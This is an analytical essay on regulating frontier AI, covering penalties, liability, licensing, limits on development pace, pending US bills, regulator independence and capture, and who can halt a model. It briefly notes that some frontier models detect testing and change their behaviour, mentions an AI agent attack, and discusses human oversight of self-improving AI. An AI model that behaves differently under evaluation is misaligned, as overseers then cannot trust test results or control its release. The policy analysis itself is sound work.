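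These figures leave out reputational damage and lawsuits, and the 10 per cent rise in revenue is an assumption. Still, SB 53's penalty is so small that a rich company would comply mainly for other reasons. One remedy is a daily fine. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, allowed up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its reporting rules and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Thirty days of defiance could cost $300 million, slightly more than the gain in the example. A wilful violation would also be a crime.

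The Commission's power to restrict sales may deter companies more than its fines do. If a quarter of the company's revenue came from the EU, losing that market for three months would cost it $4.25 billion in sales, about twice the largest fine in the table. But the restriction would also hurt European businesses that had built the model into their work, so the Commission would have to be willing to upset them.

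### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability lets people harmed by a model sue its developer. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and how much the harm cost. That is hard when the evidence is on the developer's servers and nobody has agreed what reasonable care means for a frontier model. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the model caused the harm and how much the harm cost.

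The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from three House members, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This liability rule fits an attack like the one on Hugging Face well, because the developer alone chose which model to run and how to confine it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that relies on a duty of care, a legal obligation to act with reasonable caution.

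The EU has taken a narrower approach. The Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but a revised directive on defective products treats software as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and people injured by defective software will then not have to prove fault. The directive compensates only natural persons, so it offers little to a company whose systems have been hacked by an AI agent.

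Liability is attractive because officials don't need to know in advance which precautions work. A developer that must pay for accidents has reason to find out for itself. Liability works best for harms of moderate size that investigators can trace to a particular model, and much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, but could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only about a tenth as much on prevention as the danger justifies.

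Compulsory insurance closes part of that gap. An insurer with money at stake can charge careless developers more and refuse to cover a company that won't accept inspections. The United States already requires insurance for nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator must buy private coverage, currently $500 million for each site, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The two layers total about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount, which critics regard as a subsidy because the public bears the rest of the risk.

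AI risk is hard to price because insurers have long records of car crashes and house fires but almost none of catastrophes caused by AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some large American insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. And no insurer could pay a trillion-dollar claim. As a partial answer, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked something far worse, courts should add damages for the disaster that could have happened. The developer would then pay for the uninsurable risk while it was still solvent, but a jury would have to estimate the damages for a disaster that never happened.

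### Approval before release

Licensing lets a regulator judge a product before its release instead of after it causes harm. The main model is the approval of new drugs by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). After testing a compound in the laboratory and on animals, a company must submit its plans for human trials to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. The company then usually runs three stages of trials. The first tests mainly safety and dose in a few dozen people, and the last tests whether the drug works and may involve thousands. The company sends all the results to the FDA, whose staff aim to finish a standard review in about ten months and an urgent one in six. The agency approves the drug for stated uses if the benefits outweigh the risks, and can withdraw approval later if new dangers appear.

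The burden of proof is on the company throughout. If the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market, whereas under a system of fines the product stays on sale. Under a 1938 statute, a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time. Congress ended that in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Legislators writing a licensing law for AI also have to decide what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. Automatic approval protects companies from a slow agency, but it allows AI systems to go on sale before an understaffed agency has finished reviewing them.

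Drug-style approval is hard to apply to frontier models. A trial can measure whether a pill lowers blood pressure, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it has none, because someone may later find a better way to draw one out. The MONITOR Act would nevertheless require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

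Frequent updates are another mismatch, and the FDA has developed a useful tool for handling them. A medical device that relies on machine learning may improve as its maker retrains it on data from new patients, but a full review of each update would take too long. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what results are acceptable, and assesses the risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application. Any other change normally goes back to the agency if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

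A pre-approved plan for a hypothetical program that spots irregular heartbeats might allow retraining on recordings from new hospitals, as long as the program still catches 95 per cent of cases in a fixed test. Teaching it to diagnose heart failure would need a new application. A regulator could similarly approve routine retraining of a frontier model in advance, as long as the model's scores on tests of hacking and weapons knowledge stayed below agreed limits. A large jump in any score would trigger a new review. The approach is weaker for frontier models than for medical software because the most worrying changes are the ones nobody thought to list, but it would still spare examiners from reviewing dozens of minor updates.

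### Objections to licensing

Delay is the most common complaint. A ten-month review would last longer than many frontier models stay at the frontier, and people would lose the benefits in the meantime. Opponents also worry about foreign competitors. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive in AI. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, gave the usual reply in a story that the Office of Rep. Lieu republished: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." The comparison is fair for customers such as hospitals, which may adopt AI sooner if they trust the approval, but less so for a developer whose foreign rival needs no licence. A legislature cannot remove the delay, but it can shorten it with firm deadlines, enough examiners and a limited release to trusted users during the review.

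Licensing may also protect the companies that are already ahead. OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and a leading company has the lawyers and safety staff to obtain one. Lawmakers can reduce the burden on newcomers. The FDA, for example, charges more than $4 million to review a new drug that needs clinical data, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. The July version of FRONTIER put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Even so, a start-up that grew quickly would eventually have to apply to an agency that knew its established rivals well.

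In the United States, a licensing rule for AI models could be challenged as a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens. US courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A developer could argue that a model's weights are a publication, or that its answers are speech, and that needing a licence is like needing a censor's permission to publish.

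Courts have partly accepted similar arguments about computer code. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges held that rules requiring a licence to export encryption code were an unlawful prior restraint. The full court cancelled that decision by agreeing to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a different appeal court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A licence that depended on whether a model can break into computers would be more like the DVD case, while one that depended on the political views in its output would almost certainly fail.

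In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film licensing only if the censor had to justify a refusal, any restraint was brief and a court could quickly review it. The emergency orders in the July version of FRONTIER have similar procedural safeguards. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, the government would have to justify it at a hearing, and the developer could go to a federal court in Washington. A full licence is more exposed to legal challenge because the developer cannot publish until the government approves. Rules on training or on a company's internal use of a model are probably the safest from challenge, since they restrict conduct before there is anything to publish.

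Disclosure laws force companies to speak, so they carry a milder version of the same risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeal court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A report on whether a model can help make a weapon is closer to an ordinary safety label, which courts usually accept.

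### Limits on the pace of development

A licence applies to one model at a time, so a developer could pass each review and still advance faster than anyone can study the results. This worry is greatest for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill that the Office of Rep. Whitesides presents as a response, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems carry out AI research on their own, but it would not limit the pace of that research.

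The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require a company to state how fast its models' capabilities, or the resources that go into them, will grow, and then to stay within those limits. CAISI could also require the company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capabilities addresses the danger directly, but it needs a scale on which one model can be measured as twice as capable as another, and no such scale exists. A limit on resources is easier to check, but models can still improve through better methods. Suppose a company may double its training compute every six months, or fourfold in a year. If better methods also let it get three times as much out of each operation every year, its models improve as though compute had grown 4 × 3 = 12 times. If AI systems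 do the research, methods may improve even faster, so the limit would be least effective in the situation for which it was written. Requiring human researchers to approve each major experiment would address that more directly, though they could end up approving work they no longer understood.

Pacing slows useful work as well as dangerous work. A country that adopts it alone also gives its rivals time to advance, which is why the employees called for an international effort in their statement.

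### Prohibition

A ban looks like the simplest power because officials don't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned practices such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated matters. The maximum fine for breaking these bans is 7 per cent of turnover, more than double the limit for general-purpose models. The bans are workable because an inspector can see what the system is for.

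Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban AI above a certain level of ability. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with a list of "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill includes precursors because a ban on superintelligence alone would be useless if nobody could recognise it until it existed. But the broader the list, the more ordinary systems it bans. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would make today's AI a crime. Casar has since spoken of a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

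People who expect a catastrophe prefer a ban to a licence because no test could show that a superintelligent system was safe, while sceptics think a ban gives up enormous benefits to avoid a speculative harm. Regulators enforcing a ban for decades would also have to deal with training methods that needed less and less computing power.

### The bills before Congress

Three of the bills that members of Congress had published by early December 2026 would regulate frontier AI without banning it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

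| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main power | Disclosure, outside assessment and power to block | Licence | Binding standards, liability and limits on pace |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
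| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The independent verification organisations in the table are private bodies that the government would approve to examine developers. Schiff had argued in September for monitors inside the companies. In Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, he described truly independent monitors as among the most promising suggestions. The SAFE AI Act would instead place public employees inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release.

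Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, testing could show whether a system had one of the forbidden traits. A good safety result would not make a superintelligent system legal, because Congress itself would have banned it.

FRONTIER has changed the most. It began as a draft released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced in July overrode fewer state powers. It would still have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting, which would have displaced the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Representative Scott Peters, a supporter, praised the bill for setting uniform standards in place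 of separate ones in each state, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. ARI objected to the override and the lack of a whistleblower channel in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte no longer formally supports it, although Trahan says they are still talking. Much of the July bill's appeal to companies and Republicans was its uniform national rule, so removing that rule may have made the bill better for California but harder to pass. The SAFE AI Act also leaves stronger state laws in place, and its co-sponsor Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

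The revised FRONTIER Act still sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July version, called it "still a visibility bill at heart", though one with a strong enforcement power. The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That meant a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

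The July text also made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds. This would protect developers from improvised interventions, but it would leave the government powerless to act on a serious danger that didn't meet the definition. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes a related complaint that a draft Anthropic circulated in October could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

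The bills are slow to take effect. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gave large developers a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The largest would also need a verification organisation, but only a year after the government had licensed the first one able to take on a client. Since officials had 180 days to write the licensing rules, that duty might not begin until 18 months after the bill became law, or later if no suitable organisation applied.

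Congress has been slower than that. In September, senators saw no timetable for a vote on the AI bills before them, including Sanders's ban and Senator John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If the next Congress passed the SAFE AI Act by March 2027, which would be very fast, most of its duties would begin in September 2028.

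## Building the regulator: mandate, independence, money and expertise

The three main bills before Congress would all put the new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. The designers of any such regulator have to decide what it is for, who can fire its leaders, who pays for it, and how much of the work it can leave to the companies. Older regulators have tried most of the options, some of which failed badly.

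### Whether one agency can promote and regulate

A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage nuclear power, protect the public from it and keep making nuclear weapons. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that these jobs proved incompatible within a single agency.

The AEC's leaders knew that an accident could destroy the new industry, but they feared stifling it with rules. They let a company start building a reactor once they had "reasonable assurance" that it could run safely, and left the remaining questions until later. By the time the company applied for a licence to operate, it had spent most of its money, which made it much harder for the AEC to refuse. In 1956 the AEC let a group of electricity companies build an experimental reactor near Detroit although its panel of outside safety experts had reservations,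 and ten years later some of the reactor's fuel melted.

Public trust in the AEC had declined by 1971, when a federal appeals court ruled that the agency's reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". The next year, its plan to store nuclear waste in a Kansas salt mine collapsed after outside scientists' doubts about the site proved right. The AEC had also imposed some strict safety requirements over the industry's protests, but the controversies obscured them. An agency that both promotes and regulates an industry can lose credibility even when it regulates well, because outsiders can't tell which role shaped a decision.

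Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, though safety was not the only reason. After the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon wanted an agency that could license nuclear plants faster. Both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate promotion from regulation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Our History*. Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025) recounts that the new law gave regulation to the NRC and created another agency for energy research, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

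The NRC had the final say on safety, so officials promoting nuclear power could no longer easily overrule it. But even with a clear mandate, it lacked some of the knowledge it needed. In 1979, four years after the NRC opened, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and government and industry experts gave the public contradictory accounts of the danger.

The main AI bodies all share a department or office with officials who promote AI. The US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025 and told it to serve as industry's main contact in government and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The EU's AI Office has some units that enforce the AI Act and others that support AI research and adoption. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to a ministry that also tries to attract AI investment.

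None of these bodies has the AEC's stake in building the technology, and a small country may not have enough experts for two agencies. A less demanding safeguard is to give the safety staff their own head and budget and have them publish their findings before the promotional side can ask for changes, and this is easier to arrange now than after a scandal.

### Who can dismiss the regulator

A president can still pressure a separate agency if he can fire the people who run it. For 90 years, US law allowed Congress to guard against this by setting up commissions whose members served fixed terms and could be removed only "for cause", which usually meant inefficiency, neglect of duty or serious misconduct. A commissioner who ruled against the president's allies could expect to keep her job.

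The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* removed most of that protection. In March 2025 President Trump had fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He did not accuse them of misconduct, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for him. It held that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that the president must be able to remove anyone who uses that power on his behalf.

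If an AI regulator could fine a developer or halt a model, the president could almost certainly fire its head without cause under the same rule. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports that the dissenting judges listed the NRC among the agencies whose heads a president could now fire this way. The ruling changes little for the bills that would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, because the president can already fire the Commerce Secretary at will.

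The Supreme Court majority argued that presidential control makes a regulator accountable, because voters know whom to blame for a disaster or a needless delay. It also argued that officials free of the president often become more subservient to Congress rather than neutral experts. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences for the country. Congress gave these agencies legislative and judicial powers as well as executive ones, and the president now controls all of these powers.

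On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Congress probably can't give an AI regulator the same protection, because the Court based that exception on a long tradition of shielding central banks from politics, and no AI regulator has such a history.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes other tools Congress has. Congress can require the Senate to approve appointments, set a quorum (the minimum number of members who must be present), or require more than a simple majority for a decision. On most commissions the president's party holds a bare majority, so if a commission of five needed four votes for a decision, the three members from the president's party would have to win over at least one of the other two.

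The president could respond by firing the other two. The remaining three could never reach four votes, so the agency could not act. Under a licensing law, no new model could then go on sale, which would give the president a strong reason to fill the seats. But if the law relies on emergency orders, the agency could not stop anything, which would suit a president who wanted no enforcement. One solution is to let a simple majority halt a model and require four votes to lift the order, though a divided commission might then keep a harmless model off the market.

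Another option is to separate fact-finding from enforcement. The Court left room for bodies that use no executive power, and its test, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, is whether an agency "executes" a mandate from Congress "against private parties". A body that only tested models and published the results might pass, although courts have not yet settled the question. Its head could then report an unwelcome result without fear of dismissal, while an official who answered to the president decided how to respond. The Court also left open how far its reasoning applies to lower-ranking staff. This matters for AI because a technical employee several levels down will usually be the one who finds dangerous behaviour.

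### Who pays

Regulators that depend on taxes compete for money with every other public service, and a hostile legislature can underfund them. Charging the industry avoids that, but it can give companies something to bargain with. The FDA, the best-studied case, has collected large fees from drug companies since 1992 in return for promising to decide quickly on their applications. By 2008 it was promising to decide 90 per cent of new drug applications within ten months, and the fees paid for about half of the $680 million it would spend reviewing new drugs that year, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

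In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked for signs that the deadlines were rushing reviewers. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They found that 14 per cent of the near-deadline drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

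The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that FDA official Douglas Throckmorton pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, denied that deadlines affected safety at all, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

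Carpenter published a correction that July. He admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings, and said the FDA's own records had missed "a whole bunch". In the corrected data, 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs (about 13) had serious problems, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others (about 11). That made the near-deadline drugs three times as likely to have problems, down from nearly five times. Because so few drugs in either group had problems, a handful of missing warnings could change the result a good deal.

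Carpenter and other colleagues published a follow-up in 2012 that again linked deadlines to safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the question with cleaned data and more controls, and found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the critics were not disinterested either, but their objection is serious. A drug with worrying trial results may take longer to review and so end up close to the deadline. It would then be riskier than the others even if nobody had hurried the review.

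The evidence that deadlines make drugs less safe is therefore weak. There is better evidence that they change how an agency works, since even Throckmorton's defence was that most approvals come right at the deadline. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter's team wanted the FDA to rely more on extra staff and less on deadlines, and thought reviews would stay just as quick.

An AI regulator could take the industry's money without promising anything in return if the legislature fixed a levy as a share of each company's revenue. No company would then be paying for a particular review or able to negotiate the terms. Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $68 million a year from that company alone. By comparison, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute in the 2024 budget. However, the regulator's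 income would rise and fall with the industry's sales, so lawmakers would do better to set the agency's budget first and then divide the cost among the companies.

### What a regulator can leave to the companies

No regulator has enough staff to check everything itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore lets aircraft makers choose employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people.

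The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. It acted on the reading of a single sensor. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing increased the distance MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

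The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an inquiry by aviation authorities from several countries, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not properly understood MCAS. Boeing had not updated some of the documents the FAA relied on, and information about the system was scattered across other documents. FAA engineers could not see how the change affected the whole aircraft, so they had little reason to take the work back from Boeing.

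The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees who represented the FAA and responded, 39 per cent said they felt undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The report described cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the FAA's own technical experts.

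Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA a say over which of their employees may represent it, and forbids managers to interfere with those employees. Congress kept delegation because the FAA could not have hired nearly enough engineers to do all the work itself.

AI developers already do most of the testing of their own models, for much the same reason. Like MCAS, a model can change after its first assessment, in its case when the developer trains it further or connects it to new tools. A regulator could leave routine tests to the developer, provided the developer reported such changes and the regulator repeated a random sample of the tests. If a company misreported 20 of 200 test results, repeating 10 tests would catch at least one false result about two times in three, and repeating 30 would do so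 about 97 per cent of the time. The regulator would still need people able to design new tests, because repeating the developer's tests cannot find a danger the developer never tested for.

### How capture works, and how to recognise it

The FAA case looks like regulatory capture, but neither inquiry's account depends on bribery. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and shape it to their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. They usually win because a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than a large public whose members each have little at stake.

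Suppose a weak safety rule saves five AI companies $200 million each and exposes 300 million people to an average of $10 of harm. The public loses $3 billion, three times what the companies gain. But each company has a strong reason to lobby because it stands to gain $200 million, while hardly anyone will write to a legislator over $10.

Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) surveys the ways companies influence officials, including bribes, job offers, threats and control of information. The evidence on job offers is not clear-cut. An official who hopes to work for a company later may go easy on it, but she may also regulate it strictly to show her expertise, since companies pay for that.

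People often call a regulator captured because they dislike its decisions. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter, of the FDA study, and the historian David Moss say a critic should have to identify the policy that would have served the public, show that the regulator moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and caused this shift. In the same book, James Kwak described "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook because they admire its people or move in the same circles. This is a particular risk in AI, where government testers and company researchers often trained together and may move between government and industry several times.

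Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), the best-known study of capture in AI policy. Fifteen experts raised agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials work on, while 13 raised advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and 9 control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. The counts don't measure how much each kind of influence changes policy, and 17 people who work in the field may share its assumptions.

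The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes a more concrete case. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March 2026. Media reports nevertheless credit him with persuading Trump in May to hold back the executive order on testing frontier models, and he dropped his opposition once the government's review period fell from 90 days to 30. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this shows that policy moved in the direction much of the industry wanted and that someone from the technology business pushed for the change. It does not establish what review period would have served the public, which also has an interest in innovation, and Trump's stated worry was that a long review would stifle it.

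A regulator that depends on the industry's knowledge needs different treatment from a corrupt one. The dependent regulator cannot reproduce a company's test results, learns about new risks only from the company, and uses the company's definitions because it has none of its own. It usually changes its mind when given independent evidence. One useful measure is how much access its testers have. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes weighting hours of testing by access, with full weight for testers who can examine a model's internals and one-fifth for those who can only send it questions. With these illustrative weights, 1,000 hours of outside questioning count as 200.

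Other signs of corruption include unrecorded meetings, an official who negotiates for a job with a company while handling its case, and special treatment for one company over its rivals. A corrupt regulator also tends to ignore independent evidence. When managers overrule their technical staff without giving written reasons, either problem may be the cause, and an investigator can find out which by checking whether the managers had evidence that the staff lacked.

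More staff, better access and more computing power will reduce a regulator's dependence on AI companies, but they won't prevent corruption. Rules on meetings, gifts and later employment address corruption, though they can worsen dependence if they are too strict. For instance, a five-year ban on working for AI companies after leaving the regulator would put off many of the researchers it most needs.

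### The bodies that exist

The EU, the UK and the US each have a public body that works on frontier models, but only the EU's can compel companies to act.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | European Commission | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department |
| Earlier name | None | AI Safety Institute, until February 2025 | US AI Safety Institute, until June 2025 |
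| Staff | More than 125 in 2025 | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Much smaller in 2025 |
| Money | Part of the Commission's budget | About £66 million a year | Up to $10 million in the 2024 budget |
| Power over developers | Can demand information, test models, fine companies and restrict sales | None; tests by agreement | None; tests by agreement |

Relatively few of the AI Office's staff work on the safety of the most advanced models, so its headcount overstates its capacity for that work. Many work on research funding, adoption and other parts of the AI Act. A scientific panel of independent experts gives the office a source of knowledge outside the industry and can formally alert it to a dangerous model. The UK institute has no powers but is the best equipped for testing. Its annual budget, though, is only about what Anthropic took in every 12 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

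The two renamed bodies also changed direction. When the UK government replaced "safety" with "security", it said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Mehta describes a similar shift at CAISI toward standards and innovation, with its evaluations focused on hacking, biological and chemical risks. A government can make such changes by announcement when a body's duties are not set out in statute. Listing those duties in law would protect a body more than a promise of independence would.

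A regulator needs money mostly to hire experts. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, and a frontier developer may pay an experienced researcher several times that. Congress has long exempted some financial regulators from the scale, and it could do the same for an AI agency. An agency can also easily lose the experts it has. The Trump administration cut the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The June 2026 executive order then made that agency one of three assigned to set up the classified tests of frontier models.

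Good staff may not be enough if models become much harder to assess. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the FDA's regime for AI medical devices as strong on accountability, in part because most of the devices are narrow systems whose performance FDA reviewers can still judge. Rost made the ratings alone, so another analyst might score the same bodies differently. Frontier models are harder to judge because some can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. An agency that cannot detect this will get misleading results, however independent it is.

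### Whether the tester should also be the regulator

The UK institute and CAISI see models before release because developers voluntarily give them access. Supporters of this voluntary arrangement argue that companies share more with a partner than with a regulator that can punish them. A developer that finds an alarming ability in its model may ask government scientists for help if the conversation stays technical, but it will probably call its lawyers first if those scientists can fine it.

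Aviation offers some support for this view. In the 1970s pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. In 1976 NASA, the US space agency, began collecting the reports instead, and it removes the names before passing on the lessons. Pilots have since sent in far more than a million reports. The comparison is imperfect, because anonymity usually protects a pilot who reports a near miss but would not protect an AI company if everyone knew it had built a dangerous new model.

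The opposing argument is that a test does little good if nobody has to act on the result. Mehta makes this point about CAISI, which has no mandate to require incident reports or enforce anything. A tester that works by invitation also depends on its hosts for access and may soften its reports to keep it. That kind of dependence leads to capture. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that the UK had set up a safety institute but had not regulated the development of frontier AI, although the government elected in 2024 had promised to. The paper proposes a new, flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development.

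Joining the two jobs would save money, spare scarce experts from working in two places, and let the people who understand a result decide what to do about it. But the AEC's history is a reason for caution, because an agency that has spent months helping a company fix a model may find it hard to then declare the model unsafe. In the United States, *Slaughter* is another reason, because giving a body enforcement powers also lets the president remove its head.

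Under Mehta's own proposal, CAISI would do the technical evaluation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, would be the legal recipient of the reports. For that to work, CAISI would need a duty to pass on serious findings, and the Bureau would need a deadline for answering them in writing. Both bodies would still be in the Commerce Department, so the same Secretary could overrule them. CAISI would also need a legal right to examine models, because a company that expected a bad result could otherwise stop giving it access.

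## Checking what companies do, and being able to stop them

A legal right to examine models gives an outsider access, but access is only the first of five steps, and the check fails if any of them is missing. The outsider also has to notice that something is wrong and challenge the people who want to go ahead. Someone with the authority then has to decide, and if the answer is no, the training run, release or running system has to stop.

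If each of these five steps works nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five will work 59 per cent of the time (0.9^5). If nobody outside the company can order a stop, and the company acts on a warning only half the time, the figure falls to 33 per cent. Better testing can't make up for that drop, since even perfect access and detection would raise the figure only to about 40 per cent.

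### What a company should be able to answer

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control is the ability to monitor a system and shut it down, which is little use if nobody knows who may order a shutdown. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to make that decision.

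They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions publicly. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who is answerable if it goes ahead? Who outside it checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens if AI systems build new ones faster than anyone can review them?

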